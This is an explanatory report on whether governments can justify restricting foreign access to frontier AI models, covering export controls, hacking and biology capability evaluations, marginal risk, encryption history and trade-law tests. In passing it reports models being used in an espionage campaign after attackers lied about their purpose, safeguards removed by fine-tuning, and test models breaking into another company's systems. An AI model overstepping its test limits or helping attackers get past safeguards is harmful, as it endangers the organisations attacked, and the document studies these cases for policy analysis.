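# Justifying Restrictions on Access to Powerful AI Models Across Borders

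## What does it mean to restrict access to an AI model?

In a hypothetical case, a software team at a hospital in Ghana has built a tool that turns doctors' notes into discharge letters. The tool sends each note to a model that an American company runs on its own servers. One morning every request returns an error, because the US government has ordered the company to cut off all customers outside the United States. The stated reason is that the model might help someone break into computer networks. The hospital's contract offers no remedy, and its engineers cannot tell whether the danger is real or whether US officials simply want to keep the model in the country.

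An access restriction is any rule or decision that keeps some people, organisations or countries from using or obtaining an AI model. Such restrictions matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few firms in the United States and China build. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call these two countries the producer states and say they account for about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. In June 2026 the United States required the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person could use two of its newest models, and in October China proposed licences for sending its own most advanced models abroad. Both governments cited security. Whether other states should accept such reasons depends partly on what exactly a producer is withholding.

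### Weights, hosted access and open release

For practical purposes, a model is its weights, the billions of numbers (trillions in the largest models) learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends text to those servers, the model runs there, and the user receives only the answer.

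*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists, in order, several steps between total secrecy and full publication. A developer may keep a model entirely to itself, offer it through an app, or offer it through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to the model. It may also let customers fine-tune the hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. A more open step is to publish the weights for anyone to download, with or without the training data and code, which makes the model open-weight.

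The Ghanaian hospital uses an API. The provider runs every copy of the model, so it can end access by rejecting requests from certain accounts or stopping the servers, and the hospital keeps only the letters it has already produced. A developer that publishes a model gives up that power. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the model down, which deters casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, anyone who has stored a copy can keep running it and share it. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, jointly produced *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It describes release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. It adds that the developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what, or make anyone install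 a fix.

If the hospital had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no order from abroad could have stopped it from using the model. It would still have depended on others, because the largest open models need a great deal of computing power and skill to run, the chips come from abroad, and the developer may never publish the next version. A government that wants to restrict open-weight models therefore has to target future releases or hardware.

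The safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks also work differently for hosted and downloadable models. Training builds a tendency to refuse into the weights themselves, while the filters that check requests and answers, and the monitoring of accounts, run on the provider's servers. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals and can remove them with further training. Tse and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken these refusals by accident. A hosted model keeps all of its safeguards, but Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

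Hosted access can also let others copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student acquires some of the teacher's skills even though the teacher's weights never leave the server. Stealing the weights is a more direct way to get those abilities. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could hold off the best-resourced attackers.

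### Forms of restriction, from mild to severe

| Form | What it does | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing certain requests | The model declines some tasks for every user | The developer, or a government that sets safety rules |
| Vetting users | Customers must show who they are, and sometimes why they need the model | The developer or a cloud company that resells the model; a government can require it |
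| Staged release | A small group gets the model first and larger groups follow | The developer, sometimes at a government's request |
| Blocking countries or owners | Nobody in a listed country, or no company with a listed owner, gets access | The developer through its terms of use; a government through export or sanctions law |
| Licensing by nationality | Foreign persons get access only under a government licence | A government |
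| Withholding the model from everyone | No outside user gets access | The developer, or a government with the power to forbid release |

The mildest restriction would hardly affect the hospital, which doesn't need a model's help with hacking. Vetting would require more from it. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves identity checks for customers with "high output needs" and caps the number of requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes stricter rules for the most capable systems, allowing only hosted or contractual access, with logging and revocation, so that an identifiable party is responsible for every use. Neither scheme has to involve checking nationality, but a small foreign hospital may still find it harder than an American one to produce documents that an American company recognises.

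Staged release gives testers time to find faults before a model reaches the public, but it also creates a group of insiders with access that others lack. In April 2026, Anthropic judged a model too dangerous for general release and gave access to a few dozen selected organisations under the name Project Glasswing (Mondaq, *License To Model*, 2026). A scheme like this delays access for people who are included in a later stage and excludes those who never are.

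Restrictions based on ownership can apply to companies operating abroad. An American rule of November 2026 on advanced chips depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese firm's subsidiary that rents computing power in a third country therefore counts as Chinese, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule covers computing power, but a government could use the same test to restrict access to models.

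Licensing by nationality is part of export control, the body of law that requires a government licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad or gives them to foreign persons. The government may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and the export is banned until it decides. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that Chinese law lets companies export "restricted" technologies with a licence but bans all exports of "prohibited" ones.

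*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the American deemed-export rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A nationality rule can thus bar a foreign engineer in San Francisco from using a model she helped to build. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites reporting by The Information that American officials had already floated a bar on foreign employees' access to frontier models and dropped it after companies objected. A provider that does not know its customers' nationalities can obey a nationality rule only by shutting out everybody.

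The difference between weights and hosted access also matters in law. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control because they are the technology itself, and notes that remote use of American software has not traditionally counted as an export. China's draft makes a similar distinction. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft would require licences for transferring the weights of models above certain thresholds, with simpler procedures for open-source technology, but would let customers abroad keep using the models through apps, websites and online services. The American order of June 2026 went further and covered hosted use. A hospital that rents an American model could therefore lose access to it, while a hospital waiting to download the next Chinese model might not be able to get it.

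The most severe restriction is to withhold a model from everyone outside the developer, whose own staff normally keep access. The *Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* goes further and proposes that nobody should build or deploy systems above a certain level of capability. But a more severe restriction is not necessarily more unequal. If no hospital can use a model, hospitals in Ghana and Ohio have equal access. A licence based on nationality denies the model to fewer people but puts them at a disadvantage to those who have it. Most of the international dispute is about unequal restrictions like this.

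### The reasons usually given

Developers and governments give four main reasons for restricting a model: misuse, loss of control, theft or copying, and keeping a lead over rivals. They often give several at once. Some of these reasons concern harm that would affect everyone, while others concern the position of whoever gives them relative to someone else.

Misuse means that a person uses the model to do damage, for instance to attack a power grid or make a weapon. It threatens everyone, since an attacker in one country can strike in any other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the management of open-weight misuse "a shared international interest" because the risks spread across borders and nobody can reverse a release. China's Commerce Ministry likewise defended its October draft by warning that malicious groups might use the technology to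 attack critical infrastructure or core government systems.

Loss of control is also a harm to everyone. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It is a weaker reason for excluding foreigners than it sounds, because a system could escape its operators' control from within the developer's own data centre. The *Singapore Consensus* focuses much of its concern about loss of control on companies that use AI to automate parts of their own safety work. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases it. The risk is a better reason to slow a model's development or watch the developer more closely than to choose among its customers.

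Theft and copying are harder to classify. A thief who steals weights can strip out the safeguards, which endangers everyone. A competitor who distils a model to sell a cheaper chatbot takes income from the original developer and narrows the lead held by that developer's country, which is a matter of relative position. Recent disputes have been more about commercial harm. In July 2026 American officials spoke of sanctions against Chinese companies for distilling American models and stealing intellectual property. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied that the United States was stigmatising Chinese firms on "groundless pretexts", meaning stated reasons that do not drive the decision.

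Governments sometimes say openly that they want to keep a lead over rivals, an aim that concerns only relative position. When the American export-control agency announced changes to its chip rules in May 2025, it said they would "maintain global AI dominance", according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. Chinese officials describe their own draft in terms of safety, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) observes that the catalogue they propose to extend has recently been used to list technologies that give China leverage over other countries. A government can defend a lead on safety grounds by arguing that its rival would handle the same model less carefully. This argument may be sincere, but it persuades only those who already share the government's opinion of the rival.

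### Legitimate and credible restrictions

A restriction is legitimate when the people it affects have good grounds to accept the reasons and procedures behind it. It is credible when an outsider can believe the stated reason without trusting the person giving it. A restriction can have either quality without the other.

Suppose that a government's tests show that a model can disable hospital equipment. The government withholds the model from both its own citizens and foreigners, under published criteria, with a hearing for objectors and a review after six months. A hospital in Ghana shares the concern and is treated like everyone else, so the restriction has a strong claim to be legitimate. But publishing the tests would show criminals the method, and this government has used safety rules to protect its industries before. A distrustful outsider has only the government's word that the tests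 took place. Promises of continued access are also hard to trust. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and that Europe built its own satellite system despite decades of alliance, because such assurances are "never fully credible".

The statement about dominance is the reverse case. An agency that admits to seeking an advantage is easy to believe, since the admission does not improve its reputation abroad, but the admission also gives the states on the losing side no reason to accept the result. Warnings from developers are more ambiguous. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some of them also advertise a model's power, at a time when developers need enormous sums from investors, although one might expect a company to play down the dangers of its own product.

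Much of the difficulty concerns non-aligned states, which are committed to neither producer's bloc. Allies of the United States can also lose access. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron of France warned in June 2026 of the damage if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. But an ally may see intelligence that others do not, and a rival may dismiss any explanation. A non-aligned state has neither the ally's information nor the rival's settled hostility, so its judgement is a fairer test of whether a reason for restricting access is credible.

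Several large states in this position work with both producers. Indian businesses, for example, use open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026), while India keeps close technological ties with the United States. Data centres in Southeast Asia have bought advanced American chips and rented computing time on them to Chinese companies. In response, the American rule of November 2026 required licences to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that too many risked ending up in Chinese hands (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

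## When is a model dangerous enough to justify withholding it?

The safety case for withholding a model rests on four claims:

1. The model gives its users a dangerous ability.
2. Those users could not get the same ability elsewhere.
3. The restriction keeps the model from the people who would misuse it.
4. Somebody uses the time gained to reduce the harm.

The case for withholding a model can fail in any of four ways. A government might withhold a model because it can break into hospital networks. If the model can do this only in a laboratory, the restriction prevents no attacks. If a free model can do it equally well, attackers will download that one. If a criminal gang can steal the weights or open an account under a false name, the restriction mainly keeps out honest users. And if no hospital repairs its network in the meantime, the restriction only delays the attacks by a few months.

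The best public evidence for the first claim concerns hacking, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner because nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment.

### Tests of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tests their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with security flaws. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about twenty machines. The attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly twenty hours. Testers give the model a connection to the network and a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), then leave it to work alone.

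Woodward and Rogoyski cite March 2026 figures from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) showing that the best public models could get more than halfway through a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 an attempt, but none could finish. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one such simulation, The Last Ones, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived the same month, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts the two models among the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began tracking it in 2023. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. The two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, according to a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center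 for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The range is easier to attack than a well-run network because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers planted for the attacker to find. The testers switched off the closed models' system safeguards to measure the most the models could do. A completed run shows that a model without safeguards can take over a small, weakly protected network once it is connected to that network.

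AISI then worked with the security company SpecterOps to build a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no planted attack route. The model must obtain the scrambled password of the chief administrator in the research division of a fictional company. In results that AISI published on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11, not counting a run that an unrelated fault cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier ranges.

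The test still left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. One of Windows' main password protections was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router fault also let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first, so the test is weak evidence of how well they can get into a network from outside. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.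 AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Results were more mixed when the security company Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 per cent for Sol, and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 17 per cent for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, Elite.

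Attackers have already used weaker models against real targets. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The group had told the model that it was doing defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski put the model's share of the tactical work at eighty to ninety per cent, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the work by hand because the model invented some of its results. The campaigns they review exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. This is good evidence that AI makes attacks cheaper and more numerous, but weaker evidence that attackers can now enter networks that were previously safe. The newest tests suggest that they may be gaining that ability.

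### The biology trial

The usual worry about biology is that a model could coach an untrained person through the laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus. Models answer written questions about this work well, but that does not show whether a beginner can carry out the steps in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested this in the summer of 2025. The trial assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants attempted tasks that together imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

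The study's main measure was whether people completed the core sequence of tasks. About 5 per cent of those with AI did, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing in a dish), 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower chance) to 2.62 (a much higher one).

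The result counts against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn beginners into virologists, but it can't settle the matter for the models of 2026, because developers have since replaced the tested models several times. Only four or five people in each group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also tested only novices, so it doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist with one difficult step. Models have since improved at hacking, but AISI itself warns against using its hacking tests to draw conclusions about other abilities. Both a government that withholds a 2026 model because of biological weapons and a critic who calls the danger imaginary therefore need newer evidence than this trial.

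### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds beyond what is already possible with existing tools. A model that explains how to guess a default password adds none, because a search engine already provides the same information. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that any claim about the danger of open models should rest on this comparison, which should also take existing defences into account.

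James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, makes this kind of argument against the American restriction of June 2026. He writes that hackers have used automated tools to find software flaws for years, and that at least four other countries equal or nearly equal the United States in hacking ability. On some estimates Mythos does in hours what other tools do in weeks, which he regards as an improvement on existing methods. He adds that missiles and chemical weapons have caused real harm that officials can point to, whereas for AI "none of this exists". That last claim is too strong, given the espionage campaign of 2025 and the recent AI-assisted attacks, mentioned by The Jakarta Post, on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. But no public account shows that these operations depended on an ability found only in the most advanced models.

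Lewis's comparison with other states also leaves out most attackers. A model that adds little to an intelligence agency's abilities may add a great deal to a criminal gang's. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors more than it changes their goals. That matters most for groups that have the motive but too few skilled people. Because marginal risk depends on who is attacking, a restriction aimed at gangs may be reasonable even if it would be useless against China.

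The marginal risk of releasing a model also changes over time. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, releasing the restricted one adds almost no risk. But a developer that compares each new model only with the latest rival may find the added risk small every time, even as the total risk grows large. A government that uses marginal risk to judge a restriction needs to consider both what alternatives are available and how dangerous they have become.

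### How far open models lag behind

AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching them with older closed models of similar ability and counting the months between their releases. It tested the models on seventy short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and on longer attacks against its ranges. On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of those ranges, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

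The open models were cheaper to run than the closed ones. A full attempt on the range cost about $85 with either closed model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which did not get as far.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes assessed a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. ExploitBench measures how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, using 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The best closed models gained full control of the target on about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

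In July 2026, Kimi K3 was far behind the closed models at writing attacks, so withholding the best models still kept some capability from attackers. But Kimi K3 could, at least occasionally, take over a small, weakly defended network by itself, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released its weights. A government can therefore no longer justify withholding a model merely by showing that it can complete The Last Ones.

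The practical gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models is smaller than the gap in their scores, because the testers had disabled the closed models' safeguards. An ordinary customer cannot do that so easily, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker may therefore prefer a weaker open model that attempts the task to a stronger closed model that often refuses.

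The NCSC now expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of the Astra models during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Past lags are an uncertain guide, though, and AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The lag also depends on whether Chinese companies keep publishing their best weights. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026), three contributors guessed that the chance of a Chinese company releasing a model equal to Mythos for anyone to download, with little government interference, was 20, 35 and 45 per cent. If they are right to doubt it, an American restriction would gain more time than AISI's figures suggest, because China would be withholding the same ability.

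### Keeping the model from the right people

A restriction that attackers can get around isn't justified, even if the model has a unique and dangerous ability. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got help from a commercial model by lying about its purpose. Customers can also weaken the safeguards of some hosted models through fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which ten chosen examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undermine the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. If a model's safeguards work, its developer can refuse dangerous requests and leave the rest of the service open. The case for withholding the model altogether is stronger when safeguards fail as easily as they did in these experiments. A disputed flaw in the safeguards of Fable 5 contributed to the American order of June 2026.

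Foreign customers may pose less danger than the organisations that run the models. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated test. A rule about foreign customers would not have prevented this accident. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and they conclude that much of the near-term risk lies in how organisations deploy and contain models.

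A rule based on nationality also gives access to criminals from permitted countries while denying it to hospitals elsewhere. Such a rule can help if the feared attackers live mostly abroad and can't easily rent an account through a front company. A government that relies on it should be able to explain why it expects both conditions to hold.

### What defenders can do with the delay

A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. New Zealand's NCSC reports in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that Mythos has found thousands of serious flaws, including some in major operating systems. If defenders get the model first, they can repair flaws before attackers have an equivalent. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

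A simple calculation shows how much the number of unrepaired flaws depends on who those defenders are. Apart from the delay of four to seven months, all the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a new model can find 12,000 serious flaws, half in systems run by organisations in the producer state and half in systems run abroad. In each group, defenders repair 1,000 flaws a month with the model and 200 without it. The number left in each group is 6,000 minus the monthly repairs multiplied by the months of delay, with a minimum of zero. The table shows how many flaws remain when attackers obtain an equivalent open model.

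| Who has the model during the delay | Flaws left after 4 months | Flaws left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5,200 at home, 5,200 abroad | 4,600 at home, 4,600 abroad |
| Defenders at home only | 2,000 at home, 5,200 abroad | 0 at home, 4,600 abroad |
| Defenders at home and abroad | 2,000 at home, 2,000 abroad | 0 at home, 0 abroad |

If the developer released the model to everybody at once, attackers would find all 12,000 flaws open. A four-month delay during which all defenders had access would reduce that to 4,000. Excluding foreign defenders would leave 7,200 open, almost three quarters of them abroad. In this example, most of the benefit comes from giving defenders the model, and a delay in which nobody can use it achieves little.

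The excluded countries still do slightly better than under immediate release, with 5,200 open flaws instead of 6,000. A foreign government might accept the delay if it were sure that nobody would use the model against it in the meantime. But in one of ChinaTalk's imagined futures, Chinese ministries receive a powerful model early and check their own systems, while the security service uses it to look for ways into foreign ones. A country excluded from an American model has the same reason to worry about American agencies.

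The example simplifies how repairs work. When a company in California fixes a flaw in a popular browser, the fix protects everyone who installs it, including people in Ghana. Excluding foreign defenders does more damage to local software and badly configured networks, which nobody abroad will repair for them. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If the model therefore raised repairs only from 200 to 300 a month, defenders at home would still have 4,800 open flaws after four months. Haigh's advice to repair flaws within hours rather than days would then matter more than another month of restriction.

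A government that justifies withholding a model by the time it gives defenders should be able to show how defenders are using that time. A national lead in AI does not repair hospital networks, although some officials would argue that the lead is a safety measure in itself.

### The displacement objection

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can increase the danger they are meant to reduce. People who lose access to a monitored service move to unapproved tools, providers in countries with weaker rules, or models on their own computers, where nobody can see what they are doing. His objection applies to restrictions that offer no supervised alternative. He expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more users where somebody can check on them, although people determined to escape oversight would still leave.

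Gomes's evidence is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Gomes also cites the more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, and programs such as Ollama and LM Studio that run small models on ordinary computers.

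The smuggling shows that some buyers will break the law for restricted hardware, but not how many others the controls stopped. An employee's use of a forbidden chatbot to write emails is weak evidence of what a criminal gang would do. Local models would probably have become popular without any restriction, since they are cheap and private. None of the evidence compares the same users before and after a developer withheld a model, which a direct test of the objection would require.

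A restriction that drives suspicious users away from hosted models could still deprive defenders of a source of warning. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have been watching.

Supporters of a restriction can reply that attackers who switch to another model get a worse tool. In July 2026, an attacker who switched from the best closed models to Kimi K3 would have gone from gaining full control of the target on about half of the ExploitBench flaws to gaining it on none. A delay of some months is useful if defenders repair their systems in that time. This argument holds only while the gap between the models lasts, and it supports a short restriction on one dangerous ability better than an indefinite ban on a whole model. A short, narrow restriction also gives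 the hospital less reason to change supplier.

Restrictions can also shorten the gap by driving customers to foreign suppliers. Lewis argues that abrupt American controls send European and Asian customers to Chinese suppliers, and that misapplied controls stimulate foreign competition. Those customers bring income to the companies whose models will later make the restriction pointless. The effect is hard to measure, but it counts against withholding a model from many harmless users to stop a few dangerous ones.

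### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to stop software from crossing borders. For most of the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Until 1996 the law listed such software with weapons. The government controlled these exports because it wanted its intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign communications.

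US export controls did not stop encryption software from spreading abroad. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. Because the controls did not cover printed books, supporters later sent PGP's source code abroad on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it to rebuild the program. Foreign developers also wrote their own software. Hoffman and colleagues, in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the government gave up most of the controls.

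The export controls had nevertheless slowed the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users. Large American companies obeyed the law and sold weaker versions of their software abroad. Netscape's browser used a 128-bit key in the domestic version but a 40-bit key in the export version. A 40-bit key allows about a trillion combinations, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in about eight days using spare time on some 120 computers. A determined person abroad could get strong encryption without much trouble, but most people used whatever came with their browser. The controls therefore partly succeeded in limiting mass use, but they would have failed a government worried about a few determined attackers, and the people who would misuse a frontier model are more like those attackers than like ordinary browser users.

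Frontier models are easier to contain than encryption was, as long as their weights stay secret. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description and run it on a home computer. Very few companies can train a model like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A government that persuades or compels those companies to withhold a model can delay access to a new ability for months. Publishing the weights largely ends this advantage, although *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints.

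The weak versions also did damage long after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers discovered a flaw they called FREAK. Many websites and browsers still accepted the old export-grade encryption, which let an attacker force a modern connection to use a key short enough to break. Some of the vulnerable websites belonged to the US government, whose export rules had led to the weak keys.

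## What tests do law and ethics set for a restriction that burdens other countries?

A restriction can slow attackers down and still treat other people unfairly. When the United States withholds a model, American hospitals may become safer while the hospital in Ghana loses the tool that writes its discharge letters. The Ghanaian hospital has no vote in American elections and little chance of winning in an American court. Law and moral philosophy offer several tests for a decision that burdens outsiders, and the tests don't all lead to the same conclusion.

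### Proportionality

Courts in many countries, including Germany, Canada and South Africa, apply some version of a test called proportionality when a government limits people's rights for a public goal. The test grew out of Prussian administrative law. It has four steps, and the government must pass all of them.

The government needs a legitimate aim, such as preventing attacks on hospitals. Courts seldom reject an aim, and a government with mixed motives can cite the respectable one, so this requirement rarely exposes a pretext.

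The measure must then help to achieve the aim. In *R v Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a law that presumed anyone caught with illegal drugs was a dealer unless they proved otherwise. Oakes had a few grams of hashish oil, and the court held that possessing so little does not make someone a likely dealer. A rule that treats every foreigner as a likely attacker relies on a similarly unsupported inference.

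At the third step, the government must show that no milder measure would work as well. West Germany kept out the French liqueur Cassis de Dijon because it contained less alcohol than German law required, and argued that the rule protected consumers. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1979 that a label stating the alcohol content would protect them too. For an AI model, milder measures include refusing hacking requests and checking customers' identities, but they count against a ban only if they work about as well as the ban.

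The last step compares the burden with the gain, which is difficult because the two have no common unit. The American judge Antonin Scalia complained in 1988 that such balancing was like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Judges can still compare the severity, likelihood and duration of each side's loss. For example, losing a model's hacking functions for six months burdens the hospital less than losing the whole model indefinitely.

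No court would apply these four steps to an American order on the Ghanaian hospital's behalf. American courts use different tests, and the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. Between states, trade law comes closest to an enforceable version of proportionality.

### The general exceptions in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members include the United States, China and Ghana, has rules on goods in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and on services in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Both agreements list reasons for which a member may break the ordinary rules. GATT Article XX permits, among others, measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" (WTO, *Analytical Index of the GATT*). GATS Article XIV also permits measures to maintain public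 order, but only against a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society (WTO, *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*).

A member with one of these reasons must also satisfy the article's opening clause, which forbids applying a measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same conditions, or to a "disguised restriction" on trade. Japan's trade ministry, METI, describes the exceptions as a guard against protectionism "under the pretext of policy objectives".

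In a 1998 case about shrimp, the WTO's appeal judges found that a measure with a good reason can still fail the opening clause. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not make their fishermen use devices that let sea turtles escape from nets. The judges accepted that protecting turtles was a proper reason. But they ruled against the United States because it had given Caribbean countries three years to comply and Asian countries four months, had negotiated seriously with only some governments, and had rejected applicants without a hearing or written reasons. The United States changed its procedures, kept the ban and won the follow-up case in 2001.

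A case brought by Antigua and Barbuda is closer to hosted AI because it concerned a service sold over the internet. The United States had banned online gambling, citing fraud, addiction and organised crime. In 2005 the appeal judges agreed that the ban was necessary to protect public morals and public order. But an American statute appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that it treated foreign companies the same way. By the same reasoning, a government that calls a model too dangerous for foreigners has to explain why its own citizens may use it.

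Judges leave each government free to decide how much risk to accept. In 2001 Canada argued that France could have allowed careful use of asbestos instead of banning it. The appeal judges ruled that France had chosen to stop the spread of asbestos disease, and careful use would have left some people exposed. A milder measure has to reach the level of safety the government has chosen. This requirement helps a government that chooses a high level and applies it at home.

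Governments have rarely won with these defences. Rangel (2022), in *WTO General Exceptions*, counted 48 attempts to use GATT Article XX or GATS Article XIV and found that two had succeeded. Rangel wrote for Public Citizen, an American consumer group that campaigns against the WTO's limits on regulation, and the count leaves out disputes that governments settled or never started. The low success rate helps explain why governments would prefer to call a measure a matter of security when they can.

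### The security exceptions

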